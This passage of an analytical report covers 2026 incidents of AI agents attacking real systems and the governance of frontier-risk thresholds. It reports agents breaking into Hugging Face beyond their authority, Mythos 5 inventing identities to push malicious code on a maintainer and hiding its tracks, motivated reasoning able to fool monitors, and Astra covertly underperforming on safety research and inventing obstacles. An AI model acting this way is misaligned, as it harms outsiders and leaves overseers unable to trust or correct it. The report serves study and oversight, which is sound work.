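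Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had also touched other services, though OpenAI had found nothing else as severe.

Much of the break-in did nothing to improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had an answer that would have passed, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent reached its answer. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents kept attacking a real company for days.

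Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their permissions. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and kept going. Another hesitated until a second agent posted "GO", which it accepted as authorisation though that agent had no authority to give it. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident was a deviation in severity. Nobody has published a total cost, but neither company has described damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. The agents' persistence is more worrying, because they got round a repair almost immediately and continued for another 11 days. However, nobody was trying to stop them during that time. OpenAI began to shut down the runs once it understood what was happening, and it has not reported that the agents found any way to continue.

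### The British test of Mythos 5

A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while running seven models through simulated hacking exercises, in 122 runs. No model had to escape this time, because AISI had left the internet on so that the models could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

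In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, and AISI had never seen a model aim this kind of deception at real people.

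The maintainer refused the code. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. They found no resulting harm, so the incident is a deviation, mild in both severity and persistence. It was also a near miss. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

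Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", which suggests it may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by simulating the moment before the attack. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, each stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. Yet when the researchers stopped and asked it directly, about four pieces were enough for it to say, more often than not, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

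Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers describe this pattern as motivated reasoning. Such reasoning could also defeat a monitor that reads it, because the monitor would find a calm explanation of why the attack was harmless.

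Five of the six other models the researchers tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where the models said attacking would harm real people. For some of these models, the gap between what they said and what they did was clear only when the researchers phrased the question in a particular way. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested.

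These experiments were simulations, so a model that decided its surroundings were fake was correct. That weakens the result, but in July Mythos 5 had also concluded that a real person was fake.

### Anthropic's own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its records, where it eventually found four tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). IT Brief describes one case in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to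 get further into its infrastructure.

These cases affected outsiders more than AISI's did, though they are still deviations. The behavior is also more excusable than in AISI's test, because Claude's instructions described the world incorrectly.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed milder behaviour that it had seen in evaluations and in its internal use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude running commands on an outside server by exploiting a basic flaw, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, getting round the limits of a tool for fetching web pages, and submitting sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four break-ins and says they had minimal impact.

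The incident that made headlines involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had told to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip, writing that it recalled seeing somebody who matched the description, though the page gave no description. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it in October, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported.

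The model probably did not exceed its authority in this case. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A sensible person would have known not to send the tip, even without a rule against it. The incident is among the mildest forms of deviation, and it shows that a model can send police a false tip without being especially good at hacking.

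### Slow to notice, quick to stop

The incidents have a pattern in common, which the dates make plain.

| Case | Earliest known action | When somebody recognised the problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | 12 May, first note to other agents | 19 July, though one team saw signs in late May | OpenAI began stopping runs that day |
| AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July | AISI stopped all runs within an hour |
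| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | The test was long over |
| False police tip | 18 July | By early October | Anthropic cut live internet access for internal evaluations |

In these cases, the people in charge did not struggle to stop any agent they knew about. The incidents lasted as long as they did because nobody was looking, or because those who saw something did not tell the right people. These failures are easier to address than a model that resists shutdown, and developers have started working on them. OpenAI later ran its current monitors over the records and found that the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

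Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, but denies that its incidents were only operational failures. Both points seem right, because better security would have contained the agents and better alignment would have reduced the need for containment.

Anthropic's wider search is somewhat reassuring because it found no further case as severe as the four the company knew about. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Most of the scanned transcripts presumably gave Claude no opportunity to reach a real system, so the rate of severe cases can't be taken as four in 481 million. Claude's review may also have missed cases, since a model that accepts bad excuses for its own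 attacks might accept them in other transcripts.

### Is Astra better behaved?

OpenAI says that Astra is its most aligned model. To test this, it added a second copy of the answer to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in nearby infrastructure that the model was not authorized to attack. On 1 September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the off-limits targets in 56 percent of these simulated runs and Astra in none. Both models ran without production safeguards, so the results show how they tend to behave when an unauthorized route to the answer is available, and are weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

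Other results are consistent with this. In simulated office work, Sol looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. OpenAI also gave both models access to a fake message board containing improper instructions from other agents. Sol followed them 52 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

In a note added to Astra's system card on 9 September, OpenAI said that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. For example, if a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million similar runs would contain about 3,000 failures. This estimate also assumes that real-world runs resemble the test runs.

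AISI got a different result with difficult simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. It watched for attacks on software projects outside the exercise, and Astra carried them out in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to two in 500 runs. Clear instructions work very well, but a model that breaks a clear rule four times in a thousand would still cause trouble if thousands of copies were running.

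Astra often asked for permission first. In 27 percent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and it sometimes noted in its reasoning that they were automated.

AISI could not tell how far Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation affected any of this. The same uncertainty applies to the favourable results. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in about half of the samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour less often than earlier models' did. Transformer described Astra as a model that researchers "can't understand or confidently control".

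The most realistic test is probably one that OpenAI built from its own employees' work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks and simulated what each model would have done next. Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times, about once per 1,600 tasks, and Sol 73 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it tracked down a secret key and used it to read Slack messages. None of the flags suggested a larger plan. The models seem to have been overeager and to have treated anything not forbidden as allowed.

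Together, the tests support OpenAI's claim that Astra oversteps less often than Sol. They don't show that Astra is safer overall, because damage also depends on ability. In OpenAI's test against programs resembling its own software, Astra succeeded ten times as often as Sol. If a model tries half as often but is ten times as likely to succeed per attempt, it will succeed five times as often overall. This is only a rough illustration because it combines two unrelated tests, but it explains how a company can truthfully call a model both its best aligned and its most dangerous. Anthropic did nearly that with Mythos Preview in April, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

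### Weaker work on safety research

On 4 November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, some framed as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the capabilities version. Sol showed essentially no gap.

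This barely counts as a deviation on Apollo's scale because no outsider lost anything. It may still be the most troubling result of the year for people who expect AI to help make AI safe. The behaviour is harder to detect than a break-in, which leaves traces on a server, because the resulting work looks much like any other mediocre research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. AISI had also tested Astra for sabotage of safety research before its release and found no instances.

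A milder interpretation is that Astra had defensible objections but handled them dishonestly. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, and many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, might trouble anyone. The company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But an organisation can work much more easily with an employee who refuses a task than with one who pretends to do it. OpenAI found that the gap grew during training but did not find the exact cause.

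### What the researchers' warnings add

Several researchers have given warnings that go well beyond the incidents, including Coxon in a resignation post and Hubinger in an estimate of the risk of extinction. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI models from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported.

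Coxon was describing what his colleagues believe, which he was in a good position to know, and Hubinger's estimate confirms it for at least one of them. Hubinger and Christiano, however, were forecasting events with no precedent, which nobody has a record of forecasting accurately. Coxon and Hubinger both come from Anthropic, which attracts people who already worry about AI, so their agreement counts for less than two independent opinions would.

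Christiano's reasoning is easier to check than his date. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they learn to game the grading. OpenAI's investigation of the July break-in found something very similar. Elaborate cheating became more common during one of the training runs that led to the model responsible, and the training reinforced it. So the mechanism he describes is real, but nobody has observed more capable models taking over by gaming their grading, as he predicts they will.

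Experts as a group have been more cautious. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control in its strong sense, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. The report predates Mythos Preview, Astra and the July incidents.

### Laboratory accidents or early warnings

A sceptic can explain most of this evidence without invoking loss of control. The worst incidents happened in tests where people had asked models to hack, removed the filters that normally stop them and, in AISI's case, left internet access on. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents then attacked real targets. OpenAI's later experiments partly support him. When it gave the July model's tasks to a model running with ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions, the tendency to compromise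 infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The agents attacked to get test answers and showed no sign of seeking power for its own sake, and the companies they attacked recovered. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

The point about test settings is good but incomplete. The message board first appeared in training runs in May, before the hacking evaluations. Anthropic saw some of its October cases during internal use, and Astra's covert underperformance did not involve hacking. Frontier laboratories also do a lot of testing and training, so a danger confined to those activities would still matter. The danger was not confined to them, since Hugging Face was not part of any experiment.

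People who worry about loss of control put more weight on the trend. Chatbots that cheated on tests were a nuisance, but agents have now cheated by breaking into a company, cooperating in ways nobody intended and inventing people to deceive a volunteer programmer. The model behind the July break-in was roughly comparable to Sol, and Astra is far better at hacking than Sol. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It expects other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and not all of those developers will monitor their agents well.

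This argument also has a gap, because greater ability does not by itself lead to more damage. As models become more capable, their tendency to cause damage and their opportunities to do so can both fall. Both seem to have fallen at OpenAI between July and September. The case for worry depends on developers failing to keep up with rising ability, and a few months of data can't establish whether they will.

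### How far the evidence goes

There is firm evidence of deviation. Agents from two companies have acted outside their authority, against real third parties, in several separate incidents. Nothing so far amounts to bounded loss of control, because the known damage is far below $1.4 billion and people stopped the agents without much difficulty after finding them. There is no direct evidence of strict loss of control, only an argument from trends and mechanisms and the judgement of some well-informed people.

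So Sanders's phrase "machines that humans cannot control" is true only in a weak sense. Developers can't reliably direct their models, which is enough to meet the European definition, but they have been able to shut the models down. Casar's claim that today's models "cannot be properly controlled" is closer to the evidence, because "properly" allows for partial control. Sceptics who call loss of control science fiction also have little evidence for their view, unless they mean only its most extreme form.

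Some findings should shift sceptics' views. One would be an agent that attacked outsiders during ordinary customer use, with all the usual safeguards on. A more serious one would be an agent that kept operating after its developer tried to stop it, for example by running copies of itself on computers the developer did not control. AISI already tests models on simplified versions of self-replication, as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes, and consistent success on realistic versions would bring bounded loss of control much closer. Further cases of hidden underperformance would also count, especially on tasks that are less ethically awkward than evading monitors.

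There would be somewhat less reason for concern if developers began to catch unauthorised actions within minutes and outside investigators, searching records of real use, found few that the developers had missed. Low failure rates would be more convincing if they came from tests that the models can't recognise as tests, but these are currently hard to build. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their reconstruction of the July attack because it was too aware of being in a simulation, and they are now trying to make their simulations more realistic.

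## Who sets the threshold and who judges it crossed?

When a model can recognise a test, somebody has to decide how much a good result is worth. For Astra, OpenAI decided that and nearly everything else. Behind any finding that a model is too dangerous there are four jobs:

- choosing how much risk is acceptable
- defining the capability that would create too much of it
- testing the model against the definition
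- deciding what happens to a model that meets it

For drinking water, setting a threshold and judging whether it has been crossed are usually jobs for different people. A government decides how much illness it will tolerate, toxicologists turn that into a limit on lead, a laboratory tests samples, and an official closes the supply if the lead exceeds the limit. If the water company did all four jobs, its customers would have little reason to trust a good result, however honest the company was.

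### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI chose how much damage counts as severe harm, wrote the definition of Critical and ran most of the tests on Astra. Irregular and SecureBio also tested the model, but OpenAI assigned the rating. It then judged its own safeguards sufficient and released the model.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the test results. It recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee ("OpenAI Leadership" in the framework) makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The board oversees the process through its Safety and Security Committee, which can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

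The advisory group has little power of its own. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, picks its chair and can act without it. Under the framework, the group has no ability to "filibuster". Altman can therefore both choose and overrule the people who advise him on whether a model is safe to sell.

That leaves the board as the main check. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but it did not mention the board or its committee, so readers could not tell whether anyone on the board had examined the decision. Employees provide a smaller check, since they can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

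Even who runs the tests is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI denies this and maintains that the team still exists. Outsiders can't determine which account is right. The company's most consequential test results came in August, the month after the reported disbanding.

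### Rewriting the framework

A company that sets its own risk threshold can also change it. On 18 August, 11 days after saying that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios described this as a rewrite prompted by models approaching or reaching the framework's top levels. The timing looks bad because, under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt development at the level Astra seemed to have reached.

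OpenAI's defence is that the old framework no longer covered the danger. Axios reported that most of it dated from 2023, although the current version is from April 2025. The framework deals mainly with what must happen before release, but the July break-in happened during internal tests. It describes safeguards for High models at length but has almost nothing on what a Critical model needs, beyond the instruction to halt until OpenAI has worked that out. OpenAI had promised to write the missing part before any model reached the Critical level.

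So a rewrite was justified, but a justified rewrite can make the rules stricter or looser. OpenAI's revision of April 2025, which no outsider had to approve, did both. It made AI self-improvement a separate category with High and Critical levels. It also removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons and autonomous replication to a list of "Research Categories", which have no such levels. Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself, acquires resources and resists shutdown. OpenAI said its account of how this could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. That may be true, but the move left the company's main safety policy without a threshold for the ability that most worries people who fear losing control of AI.

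The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements in a risk area where another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly admit the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The rule makes some sense, since Astra's refusals protect nobody if criminals can download an equally good model that never refuses, but it lets the least careful developer influence how careful OpenAI is.

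No new version of the framework appears to have been published by early December. In mid-November OpenAI was still rating models High and Critical. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company now isolates, tests and monitors models from training to release. The worst suspicion, that OpenAI would redefine Critical to exclude Astra, has turned out to be wrong.

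The law now makes such a redefinition harder to hide. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law and Europe's Code of Practice. Its highest tier for cyber offence repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word. OpenAI can still change the tier's definition, but California's law requires it to publish the change and its reasons.

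In the same document, OpenAI says it decides how much risk is acceptable by considering the scale and probability of harm and adding safety margins. It says it does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it does not give a number for those levels.

### A government standard

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking them to take this choice away from the companies. The signers included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies, the Future of Life Institute and Alex Bores. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, independent evaluators to examine models before companies use them internally or release them, and Congress to leave states free to add their own rules. They did not propose a standard or specify how much risk is too much.

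The obvious federal body for the testing is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers already voluntarily let it evaluate some models before release. On 2 June, OpenAI proposed making such evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through that proposal line by line.

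OpenAI's version of CAISI could test a model and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. A developer that disagreed could go ahead after publishing the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it had too few staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan points out that this would make the requirement weakest when the agency was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects hiring to be the harder problem, because AI companies can pay far more for the people CAISI needs.

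Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests, as aviation regulators can. Both companies thus accepted that a public body should test their models but disagreed about who should decide what happens after the tests. OpenAI's later paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, again supports public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

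Khan's most serious objection is that there are no agreed tests yet for loss of control, or even for cyber capability, and that CAISI would develop them with the companies being tested. On self-improvement, Khan writes that whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous". The proposal also ties evaluations, liability and whistleblower protection to "severe risk" without defining the term.

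The Astra tests show how this could happen without any bad faith. OpenAI reported successes against hardened software, while Irregular saw none against "fully hardened" targets. A federal standard would have to specify which protections a target needs, and OpenAI's engineers would naturally suggest the kinds of targets they already use. If CAISI adopted those suggestions, the federal standard would use OpenAI's definition of a hardened target.

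Khan wants to keep the companies involved because they have much of the expertise, but proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. Khan also questions OpenAI's plan to have CAISI certify private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so officials could do the assessments themselves, whereas certification makes sense when a government has thousands of products to check. Officials might also start sooner, and developers wouldn't be paying them.

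The lack of agreed methods is not a reason to leave the judgement with the companies, because their own methods do not seem to be better. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". A model reaches the middle tier partly by showing that it can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported in its safety overview that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when asked to carry out sabotage, but readers could disagree about whether that counts as "reliably". A public evaluator would face the same difficulty, but would have no commercial interest in the result.

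The objection is weaker for cyber capability. Anyone with the right computer can check whether an exploit works, so the remaining arguments are about how many targets are enough and how well defended they must be. CAISI could settle both questions in public long before people agree on how to measure loss of control.

If Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working tests, developers would temporarily face neither. Khan considers this gap the main risk in OpenAI's plan, and it supports the coalition's request that Congress leave the state laws in place.

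### The export controls on Anthropic

The government has already held back models without settling who sets the threshold or who judges it crossed. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public. Export law governs what foreigners may obtain, but a company can't easily exclude foreigners from a model it offers to everyone online, so export controls can restrict public release too.

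That same month, President Trump signed the executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. The Commerce Department then showed that developers did not have full control over a release, although they could reasonably have concluded from the order that federal testing was optional.

Officials evidently judged the risk too high and decided what should follow, but they did not tell the public which capability had caused the decision. In August a group of senators was still asking the administration for the "process and standards" behind such restrictions. Without a published threshold, Anthropic's competitors could not know whether their next model would cross it. When the restriction ended, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models safer or officials had changed their minds. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint about a lack of due process applies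 here, because a company can hardly contest a finding under a standard it hasn't seen.

Some secrecy is defensible, because publishing the flaws a model had found would have helped attackers. But a government can publish the criterion and keep the evidence secret. OpenAI, which has been more open than the administration on this point, did much the same when it published its definition of Critical but withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into.

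The Commerce Department acted in this case without perfect definitions, which shows that a government doesn't have to wait for them. The case also shows that when legislators don't address the subject, officials still set thresholds, but under whatever existing law they can use.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Independent testers used to see a model only shortly before release, after most important decisions had been made. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development. Testers who see only the finished model also learn little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use.

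In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. OpenAI set much of the scope and terms of its own assessment. On 22 September it published four areas that it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for doing so, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

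The programme began on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for the other two, METR and Goodfire.

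| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |
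| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

OpenAI keeps some control over what Apollo Research and Transluce can see and publish. It can ask both to remove confidential information from their reports, though Apollo Research says OpenAI may not do this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access.

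The most important restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of such a model. If Transluce had been working at OpenAI under these terms in June and found the model prone to attacking outsiders, it could have told OpenAI and the board's safety committee but not Hugging Face.

Both organisations won the right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. The board committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, which gives the directors a source of information that doesn't depend on Altman. These are useful concessions, and OpenAI had no legal duty to make them.

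OpenAI's programme still falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz seems right that people should welcome the programme and also say plainly that it doesn't keep the promise.

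Other AI companies, like OpenAI, control what outsiders publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models earlier in the year, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Assessors accept such terms because they would otherwise get no access. Money can also complicate these arrangements. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and says that Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down the offer, which counts in its favour.

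Better terms would still leave a gap, because none of the four organisations has the job of checking whether the next model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, and none can change that definition or stop a release. All four are examining alignment, monitoring or the training process. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Illinois's auditors will have legal backing from 2028, but they too will work from thresholds that the developer chose.

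### Limits that companies would share

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also suggested that frontier developers agree on "common limits" on training that none would exceed until people could understand and monitor AI better. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

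A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. An evaluator notes the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over *n* tokens:

*log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. If he uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69, inside that window. The window is narrow, since moving from 0.70 to 0.68 raises the typical probability of a correct token only from 49.7 to 50.7 percent.

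Pachocki admits he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. He expects models in that range to become harder to audit and more aware of being tested. The proposal therefore sets a limit on general predictive ability, so nobody has to list the dangerous abilities in advance. The assumption is that models beyond the limit will pose dangers nobody foresaw.

A perplexity threshold has an advantage over a compute threshold, which goes out of date as training methods improve. If a more efficient method produced a better model, the improvement would still show up in the model's perplexity.

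A limit on perplexity per token is hard to apply equally across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. As an invented example, suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total log-loss of 910. A model that splits the passage into 1,300 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,820 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.50 and appears to be far past the limit. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need to agree on a text that none of their models had seen in training.

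A deeper problem is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it acts. Much of a model's hacking skill can come from later training that rewards it for completing tasks, and that training need not improve perplexity. One of the training runs behind the July break-in rewarded elaborate cheating, and a perplexity limit would not have shown that. Pachocki allows for this by basing the limits on "perplexity and other measurements", but the limits would then depend heavily on the other measurements, and he hasn't settled what those would be.

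On 30 November Altman and Brockman took up the idea in a post titled "People must remain in control of the future". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they want to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen the limit as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each threshold.

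*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the first check would be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI doesn't say where the threshold lies or what a developer must do to pass, and a company would need to know both before signing. Pachocki gives one example of a milestone, a successor to the current method of reading a model's reasoning, but doesn't say how well it would have to work.

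OpenAI published its own perplexity scores over time, so other companies can compare theirs. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree. Competitors that agree to limit what they build may also need assurance that they aren't breaking antitrust law.

Even a successful pact would keep all four jobs within the industry. It would stop any one company from changing the threshold alone, but the companies could still agree to change it. The state legislators who called for a pacing agreement in September at least wanted independent third parties to verify it.

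### What legislators can competently decide

Choosing how much risk a country should accept does not require a computer science degree. An expert can estimate that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to a disaster, but technical knowledge does not give the expert a special right to decide whether everyone else should bear that risk. OpenAI agreed in its June proposal that democratic governments must "ultimately determine the rules".

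Legislators have already made part of this choice without having to evaluate any models, and companies have adjusted. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harm on a very large scale, but in the document it wrote to comply with California's law, OpenAI adopts the state's far lower figures for deaths and damage.

Legislators, though, would run the tests badly and choose the wrong ones. Public models solved almost none of ExploitBench in May, and Astra had a perfect score on it by September. A law that named this test and set a passing score would have been useless within four months. Evaluators should choose the tests and be free to replace them.

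Defining a dangerous capability takes both technical and political judgement. Engineers can say what a zero-day is and which protections make software hard to attack. But whose systems count among the "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a political question. A legislature could name the services whose loss it will not tolerate, such as hospitals, power grids and payment networks, and direct CAISI to determine which abilities threaten them. Such a definition would have directed evaluators to systems such as payment networks, against which OpenAI has reported no successes for Astra.

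Deciding what to do about a result is also political. A legislature can't vote on every model, but it can settle in advance who may delay a release, for how long, on what evidence and with what right of appeal. It can also decide whether an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold. OpenAI says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a sensible rule, but OpenAI adopted it voluntarily and could drop it. Congress could make it compulsory without needing technical expertise in exploits.

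The best argument for leaving more to the companies is that they can act faster. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within weeks, while an agency that has to consult the public before changing a binding rule could take a year or more. Legislators can also be swayed by lobbying and panic, both of which were common in the autumn of 2026. These are good reasons to let companies add precautions whenever they like, but much weaker reasons to let a company remove one on its own authority.

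A legislature could let developers tighten their thresholds immediately but require them to give notice and reasons before loosening them, and bar them from applying the looser version to a model they were already testing. Under that rule, OpenAI could still have begun its rewrite in August, as it did, but it would have had to judge Astra by the April 2025 definition. OpenAI used that definition anyway, but with the rule in place the public would not have had to take that on trust.
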